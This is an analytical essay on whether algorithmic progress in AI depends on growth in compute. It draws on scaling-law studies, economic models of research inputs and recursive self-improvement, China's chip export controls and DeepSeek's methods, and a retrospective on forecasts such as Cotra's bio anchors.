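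These gains overlap. A transformer with four older parts needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, although multiplying the gains measured separately gives 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the parts don't suit each other, and swapping only the engine would then exaggerate how much engines have improved.

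The combined gain was 7.9-fold, including the switch from the LSTM. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold) would raise this to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times that.

### Why the transformer's lead grows

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same collection of web text. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute:

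L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain however large the model became. A and α are constants, and the exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer but only 0.067 for the LSTM.

To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To get within 2.5 of the floor, it needed 29 times as much. The exponents explain why the gap grew. Moving from the easier target to the harder one multiplies the compute requirement by (3.4/2.5)^(1/α):

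- Transformer: 1.36^(1/0.093) = 27
- LSTM: 1.36^(1/0.067) = 98

The LSTM's compute requirement therefore grows by a factor 3.6 times as large as the transformer's, which widens the gap from 7.9-fold to about 28-fold. By the same arithmetic, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4, even without any new algorithmic invention.

By contrast, removing four of the newer parts of the transformer barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089, so their benefit hardly changes with the size of the run. If the small difference is real, it would still add up to about a factor of two between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

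Chinchilla scaling also saves more in larger runs, in this case because the imbalance between parameters and data under OpenAI's 2020 rule grows with compute. At 10²² FLOP, the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper give about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens under OpenAI's rule, and 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens under Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's balance reaches the same loss with 3.4 times less compute. The saving is 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

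Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer under OpenAI's 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
| Change to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and newer transformer parts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

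By this estimate, two scale-dependent improvements provided 88 per cent of the gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together bring only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. The total for 2023 is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, better tokens, many small improvements outside the study or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

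### The same models can show fast progress or none

When a gain grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. The compute-equivalent gain of these models over LSTMs rises about 63 per cent a year, but their gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2.

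Almost all of the 63 per cent comes from larger training runs. If a lead grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, it grows roughly 1.7-fold with every 4.1-fold increase, even if researchers discover nothing.

A forecaster asking whether algorithms can replace faster chips should therefore compare new methods with the ones developers use now. A high rate of progress relative to LSTMs is no evidence that anyone will improve on today's transformers. Adding that rate to a transformer scaling law also counts part of the gain twice, because both already include the transformer's steeper slope.

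This argument is less of a problem for the newer estimates of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found rapid improvement among recent models, long after developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers, so that switch cannot explain the improvement. Other scale-dependent improvements may have contributed.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest training runs in the study used only about 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by their parameter and token counts. The estimate for 2023 extends the transformer line about five orders of magnitude beyond that, and the LSTM line even further, because an LSTM would need more than a thousand times as much compute to match a transformer of that size. Even the 29-fold gap seems to involve a short extrapolation, since the LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the harder target according to the fitted line.

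Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total gain over such a wide range. If the true difference between the exponents is a quarter smaller, the total gain falls from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, and if it is a quarter larger, the gain rises to 35,860-fold. In both cases, the two scale-dependent improvements still provide most of the gain. The conclusion that scale mattered is therefore more reliable than the exact total, which is very uncertain.

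This result assumes that the comparison between transformers and LSTMs was fair. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. On the other hand, all the models read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage with long texts.

The study may also miss some scale-dependent improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, while Gundlach and colleagues assume 2-fold at every scale. Training a model to reason probably needs a certain scale too, because training has nothing to reinforce if the model never solves a problem. But nobody has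 measured how the gain from such training changes with compute. Filtering data, by contrast, may help less in larger runs, according to another paper Forethought cites.

### Gains that do not need scale

Some methods do help small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls a method compute-independent if it gives similar gains in small and large runs, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large ones. From published results, it estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer, which it classes as compute-dependent. It estimates gains of about 1.7-fold each for two compute-independent methods, rotary position encoding and layer normalisation.

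They then trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each method, they compared how many training steps it took to reach the same loss with and without that method.

| Method | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
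| Both, with faster attention code | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing the matrices K and V among the attention calculations in a layer. In sparse attention, the model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. A gain below 1 means a method made training less efficient.

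These results are weak evidence for the two categories, though Sanderson and colleagues take them as support. The gains from the methods classed as compute-independent shrank in the larger model, and the combined gain fell by almost half. A method whose benefit keeps shrinking would be of little use in frontier models. The two compute-dependent methods improved with model size but never produced a gain. These two figures are doubtful, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the ordinary 110-million-parameter model, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The runs were also short, at 50,000 steps, while full training takes roughly 600,000.

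Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a more useful test of progress without extra compute. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different pairings of recipe and data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest recipe with the newest data improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year.

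Algorithms therefore kept improving at a fixed level of compute, though more slowly than is usually estimated for the frontier. Better filtering of web text contributed a lot, but a developer can filter the same text only so far. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from lower-quality text. They add that much of the work on models made larger training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little or none of the benefit of that work.

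### What it takes to find a new method

To study how much compute researchers need to develop a method, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two families of open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper.

The innovations often took little total compute to develop. The researchers who introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. OpenAI later used about 500,000 times as much to train GPT-4. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they did the same calculation faster and researchers could check them without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among chips, required hardware about as fast as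 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Barnett counts every innovation equally, so the half that would still be possible under a compute limit might provide much more or much less than half of the total gain. He leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies keep secret. He also covers only the initial training on text, not later stages such as training a model to reason.

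The compute used to develop each innovation is growing too. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it rose 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Researchers may have used more compute partly because they could afford more. This growth was slower than the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute since 2020, so published experiments have probably become smaller relative to the largest training runs. That would be surprising if most discoveries needed experiments near the frontier.

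After finding an idea, researchers still have to learn whether it works at large scale. Epoch AI's 2026 review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers might also discard a scale-dependent improvement because it looks modest in a small test. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether improvements transfer from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate over how fast software can advance by itself.

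### Whether researchers can replace compute

If compute for experiments becomes scarce, developers might hire more researchers or use AI systems to do research. Better ideas and more careful experiments could then make up for the smaller number of tests. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this possibility with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

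F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a limit. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

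Suppose γ is 0.5, compute stays at 1, and labour grows 100-fold. With σ = 2, the inputs are substitutes:

F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² = 30

With σ = 0.5, they are complements:

F = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

| Labour | Research with σ = 2 | Research with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

In the second case, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the amount of useful research. Weaker complements allow a much larger gain. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Complementarity therefore rules out a large increase in progress only if σ is well below 1.

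Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Their formula for the cheapest mix of inputs is

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a developer uses about σ per cent more compute per researcher. The estimate from 27 yearly observations is σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

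They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a developer could run near the size of its largest models, and found σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

The same purchases can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and developers use six times as much compute per researcher. Then σ is ln 6/ln 2, or 2.58. But suppose frontier training runs also become six times as large. The extra compute is then only enough for developers to run the same number of near-frontier experiments per researcher as before, and each experiment costs three times as much relative to a researcher's wage. Measured in experiments, σ is 0, because the number per researcher did not change when the price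 rose.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when they calculated compute prices another way.

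Even if the second version is closer to the truth, small experiments could replace large ones. If a test with a thousandth of the frontier's compute reliably predicts the full-size result, a developer can run 1,000 tests with the compute of one full-size run. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that this is sometimes possible, since the transformer's steeper slope showed up in very small runs. Researchers can look for such slopes by testing a method at several small sizes instead of one. But unless researchers get better at predicting from small tests, each useful test will need more compute as frontier models grow.

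Researchers could also use less compute per experiment. Barnett's data come from a period when leading companies had plenty of compute, and he expects that under a shortage they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Researchers might also work more on methods that take little compute to develop, though Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such methods could bring smaller gains.

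A direct experiment would be more informative than another analysis of past spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. If teams with small budgets found nearly as many useful methods as teams with large ones, and those methods also worked in large models, compute would be a weak bottleneck.

### What slower growth in compute would do

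Scale-dependent gains come from total training compute, not the speed of each chip. Developers could probably make up for slower chip improvement by using more chips until about 2028. If they do, larger runs will keep increasing the benefit of methods they already have.

If total compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress will probably slow too. Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency would have improved from 2017 to 2025 if compute had not grown. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the transformer. On a logarithmic scale, growing compute therefore accounts for nearly half of the measured progress.

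A rough calculation shows what this could mean for the illustrative figures at the start, in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow about threefold a year. Suppose that half of the algorithmic growth, in logarithms, depends on growth in compute. If compute per chip stalled and nothing replaced it, the results would be:

| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
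|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stall | 3.0× | 3.0× | 9.1× |
| Stall, with algorithms unaffected | 2.2× | 3.0× | 6.5× |
| Stall, with half of algorithmic growth dependent on compute | 2.2× | 2.5× | 5.5× |
| No growth in training compute, same dependence | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7× |

If algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way, algorithms would have to improve more to offset a stall in chips. The part of algorithmic progress that does not depend on compute would have to rise from 1.7-fold to 2.9-fold a year to restore the old total. The 1.7-fold rate in the last row is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han found at a fixed 10¹⁹ FLOP, but their test covered different methods and much smaller models than those at the frontier.

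Fixed compute could either speed up or slow down new discoveries. Davidson, who also worked on the method for calculating compute-equivalent gain, suggests that each increase in scale may have given researchers new, easy discoveries, because nobody had tried to design methods for that scale before. With compute fixed, they would have to keep working at scales that others had already explored. Forethought adds that past rates are a poor guide to how many discoveries remain at scales that developers have only just reached.

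The slowdown might take a few years to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth in training compute to slow by perhaps 2029, and AI progress to slow two or three years after that. The number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs has not grown so far, because those runs have grown along with the total supply of compute. Developers could run more of these experiments, which could help research somewhat, if the power supply at a single site limited the growth of the largest runs while companies kept adding chips elsewhere.

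## Whether a shortage of chips speeds work on algorithms

In the illustrative table, algorithms would have to improve 4.2-fold a year instead of threefold to make up for a stall in chips. Developers already want better algorithms as much as they want faster chips, so research would speed up only if the shortage changed what researchers do or something else added to their effort at the same time. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether scarcity has this effect.

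### What scarcity does to inventors

John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices prompts inventions aimed at "economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". By this reasoning, developers would look harder for methods that need fewer operations if chips stopped getting cheaper.

The economist W. E. G. Salter objected that a company wants to cut its total costs and does not care which cost it cuts. For a developer with a fixed budget, a method that halves the compute a model needs doubles effective compute, whether or not chips got faster that year. The developer therefore had just as much reason to look for such a method before chip gains stalled.

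Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, agreed that the wish to cut costs is too general to explain which inventions people make. But he argued that engineers can't search in every direction, so they tend to work on the most obvious bottleneck. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates demonstrated steel tools that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the usual limit was about 20. Existing lathes could not stand the strain, and manufacturers spent the next decade redesigning their frames, drives and controls.

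Strikes are a closer match for a chip shortage, because they take an input away. When boilermakers stopped work at William Fairbairn's factory in Manchester in the 1830s, he built a riveting machine to do without them. By his account, two men and a boy could then fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day, or 16 times as many per hour of labour.

Rosenberg admitted that such examples prove nothing by themselves, and successful inventions are easier to remember than failed ones. In one failure he mentions, sixteenth-century armourers responded to firearms with thicker armour until one suit weighed over 100 pounds, and soldiers eventually gave most of it up. He also saw no systematic relation between the size of a problem and the size of the discovery it leads to. A chip shortage might therefore lead to a huge gain in algorithms or a tiny one, and nothing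 would ensure that the gain equalled the missing 1.4-fold.

A shortage of an input can even discourage innovation. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2009) showed that a shortage of labour encourages new technology if the technology makes an extra worker less valuable, and discourages it if the technology makes an extra worker more valuable.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Let E be effective compute, and let algorithmic efficiency start at 1. The table shows how much a developer gains by doubling efficiency, under three illustrative assumptions about what E is worth.

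| Value of effective compute | Gain with 100 units of compute | Gain with 50 units | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| √E | 4.1 | 2.9 | Discourages research |
| ln E | 0.69 | 0.69 | None |
| 100 − 100/√E | 2.9 | 4.1 | Encourages research |

A shortage of chips encourages work on algorithms only in the last case, where a model's value approaches a ceiling. A company that needs a model just good enough for customer service may be in that position. A developer racing to build the most capable model is probably nearer the first or second case. Scale-dependent improvements make the first case more likely, since they are worth less to a developer with less compute.

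### What it took to sustain Moore's law

Even if a shortage did bring more money and people into research, progress might not speed up. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing the total research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity must therefore have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. The estimated fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how broadly research spending is counted.

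They found the same pattern elsewhere. Effective research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but corn yields did not grow any faster. Across the American economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

When progress became harder, chip companies did more research, as Hicks would have expected, but 18 times as much research only maintained the old rate of progress. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so quickly and used up ideas sooner.

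AI research has grown much faster than chip research did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that research effort at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, about as fast as algorithmic efficiency. If the two continue to grow at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency can keep improving 4.2-fold a year only if research effort does too. After five years, developers would need 5.4 times as much research effort as they would if it had kept tripling each year.

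A stall in chip progress would make this harder, because research effort includes compute for experiments. In the paper's model, growth in effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. Suppose researchers and experiments each take half the budget, and growth in experimental compute slows from threefold to 2.1-fold a year. For effort to grow 4.2-fold a year, the number of researchers would have to grow about eightfold a year.

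### AI systems as extra researchers

No company can hire that fast, but AI systems could do some of the work. Better systems would speed up research, which would produce still better systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when this feedback could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or compute. The condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

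The first term is about 1, because efficiency and effort both triple each year. For the last term, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The index rises about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

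The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Anthropic staff reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for programmers. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

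At 9 per cent, the feedback is about 60 per cent as strong as it must be to sustain itself, so the gains fade unless something else drives them. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to another of 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold as a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, and finds that AI research could cross it before any acceleration is visible.

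Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, each point would now add 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. In a note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

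However, 9 per cent is probably too high. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI speeds up only that third, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 2.9 per cent per point.

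Replacing the lost growth in chips requires less than sustaining an acceleration. AI systems would have to multiply research effort by about 1.4 every year, on top of its present growth. A 1.6-fold gain in roughly a year and a half comes close to that rate. If labour became only twice as productive, total effort would rise 1.26-fold over the same period.

In one direct test, AI systems working alone have so far contributed little. Volunteers have made 82 improvements that together make training a small language model called NanoGPT 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on improving the March 2026 version, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham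 and Shetty, 2026) suggests that those may be the gains AI agents are good at finding, and compares the agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If chips stopped improving, each AI researcher would cost more to run than if the old trend had continued, and would compete with experiments for the same hardware.

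### China's shortage of chips

American export controls have limited Chinese developers to worse chips than their rivals have since 2022, which is the closest thing to an experiment on scarcity. The controls rate a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800.

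The 2022 rules covered only chips that combined a high score with fast links to other chips, so NVIDIA could still sell China the H800, which matched the H100's speed in AI arithmetic but had slower links. The American government banned the H800 in 2023 and set stricter limits in 2025, then approved sales of the H200 that December. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best NVIDIA chip allowed at each stage with the B300, the best available in the United States.

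| Rules | Best permitted chip | Approximate score | Gap to the B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H800 | 15,800 | 3.54× |
| 2025 | H20 | 2,400 | 23.6× |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 15,800 | 3.54× |

The gap narrowed to its earlier size because the H800 and the H200 do AI arithmetic at the same speed. Measured per dollar, the gap was smaller, at 5.16-fold for the H20 and 2.57-fold for the H200. These figures compare single chips, so they are a poor measure of China's total compute. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and Huawei makes a chip almost as fast as the H200, though Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of NVIDIA's in 2025.

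The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on H800s. Del Sozzo and colleagues call its work an example of responding to restrictions with innovation. DeepSeek described its methods in two 2024 papers, *DeepSeek-V2* and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

| Technique | Bottleneck | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Training without tensor parallelism | Links within a server | No exchange of partial results in every layer |
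| Sending each token to experts on at most four servers | Links between servers | Up to half the traffic, compared with eight servers |
| Moving data for one piece of work while calculating another | Time spent waiting for data | Up to half the running time |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Speed and memory | Up to half the time for matrix multiplications |
| Mixture of experts and other changes in V2 | Training compute | 42.5% of training cost, compared with DeepSeek's previous model |
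| Compressed attention data in V2 | Memory during inference | 93.3% of the KV cache |

The first technique is the clearest response to the controls. Tensor parallelism needs very fast links within a server, and the H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to do without tensor parallelism. The third technique also helped a great deal, because moving data between servers took about as long as the arithmetic. But links between servers are slow on unrestricted clusters too, and every developer wants to save compute and memory.

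DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 beat on most of DeepSeek's tests. But Meta had chosen a simple design without mixture of experts, so Llama 3.1 is a poor benchmark for the best American methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that costs had already been falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was roughly on that trend. He supports export controls, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's success, but he was right to compare V3 with the existing trend, because progress has sped up only if it beats that trend.

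DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after the export controls began, so it has no earlier record for comparison. It also didn't start out short of chips, since its parent company had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rules barred that chip from China.

Laboratories without such limits made similar advances, often earlier. Google published large mixture-of-experts models in 2020 and 2021, NVIDIA built support for 8-bit training into the H100 in 2022, and OpenAI released a reasoning model four months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could learn from all this work. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have given DeepSeek some of the benefit of compute it had not bought.

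Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind American ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models, nearly all of them open-weight, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. At the illustrative growth rate of 9.1-fold a year, a seven-month lag is a 3.6-fold gap in effective compute. If Chinese developers had a tenth of the training compute, better methods or data must have made up the remaining factor of 2.8. We can't tell from the lag whether they invented those methods or copied them.

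That distinction matters because if chips stalled worldwide, nobody would be ahead for others to copy. A better test would compare the efficiency of Chinese and American methods as the controls change. If scarcity speeds up research, Chinese methods should have improved fastest under the strictest limits and should lose that advantage if H200s arrive in large numbers.

So far, the evidence shows that a shortage of chips changes the direction of research on algorithms, as when DeepSeek worked around slow links between chips, but not that it speeds up the research overall. Induced innovation therefore gives little support to Premise 5. AI systems that do research are a more plausible source of the extra speed, and developers would be building those whether or not progress in chips stalled.

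## What forecasts assume when chip gains slow

Forecasters have had to guess how fast chips and algorithms would improve and spending would grow, without knowing whether a slowdown in one would speed up the others. Most gave each input its own growth rate and multiplied the results, as in the formula for effective compute. The first of these forecasts are now old enough to check, and their largest errors were in their estimates for algorithms and spending.

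### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected when someone could pay for it, according to Epoch AI's summary of her draft report.

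She based the first estimate on comparisons with biology:

| Comparison | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-like network that learns from short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| The same, with tasks of medium length | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| The same, with long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
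| All the computation in the evolution of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

A task's length is the amount of a model's experience needed to determine whether a change to its parameters helped. Short tasks take up to about 17 minutes at human speed, medium ones up to 12 days and long ones up to 32 years. Cotra gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all the estimates were too low.

For the second step she made three assumptions:

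- The price of compute halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling a million-fold.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.
- Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the comparison.

With algorithmic efficiency doubling every two and a half years, these rates multiply to 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32, or about 2.5-fold growth in effective compute a year. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She expected chip gains to end, but at the rate she assumed, prices would take 50 years to fall a million-fold, so the gains would end too late to affect the median much.

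Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, compares Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI, which John Crox had collected for a similar check in 2025. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The review finds that Cotra was close on hardware prices and spending but left out longer training runs and expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when they improved by 200 per cent.

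She also assumed that spending would grow 1.4-fold a year after 2025, which looks much too low. Epoch AI finds that total spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

Cotra started her estimate of algorithmic progress from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured on AlexNet. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test but not to a transformative model that nobody has built. Her argument was reasonable, but AlexNet was an easy target, and progress tends to look slower when measured on easy targets. She acknowledged that this part of her forecast was weak, writing, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

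The error also changes how much chips matter in Cotra's model. Her estimate for tasks of medium length is about 3 × 10¹¹ times GPT-3's training compute. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow that much at a constant rate if hardware prices fall as she assumed, and if they don't fall.

| Growth in effective compute | Years with cheaper chips | Years without | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
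| Cotra's rates, 2.5-fold a year | 29 | 42 | 13 |
| Measured rate, 10.7-fold a year | 11 | 13 | 1.5 |

A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist objected at the time that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. The criticism was fair on her own figures, since a stall would have delayed her forecast by 13 years. At the measured rate, the delay would be only a year and a half, provided that developers could keep raising their spending for more than a decade.

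In a tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave their own values for some of the inputs to Cotra's forecast. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their median answers moved the date for transformative AI to about 2090, while Cotra had brought hers forward to 2040 by 2022. Most of the difference arose because they expected the price of compute to fall more slowly and spending to grow more slowly.

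Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy also multiplies software quality, compute per dollar and spending, but it lets AI systems take over part of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox's update moved it to about 2030. Roughly half of Crox's change comes from the faster measured growth rates, and the rest from his estimate that AI could already do a few per cent of AI research.

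### Optimists and pessimists about hardware

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post from 2020, is an early example of the argument that other inputs can sustain AI progress when chip gains slow. It estimates that from 2020 to 2030 algorithms would improve 100- to 1,000-fold, budgets would grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold and hardware would improve 8- to 13-fold. Multiplied together, these give total growth of between 800,000-fold and 130-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplies only about 15 per cent of that growth, so most of it would have remained even if hardware had stopped improving.

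The post underestimated growth in the other inputs. Its estimates for budgets and hardware imply that training compute would grow 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year, but the compute used to train frontier language models has grown an average of fivefold a year since 2020. Its estimate for algorithms comes to 1.6- to 2-fold a year, which is lower than most later measurements. The author had meanwhile added a note saying they were less confident in algorithmic progress.

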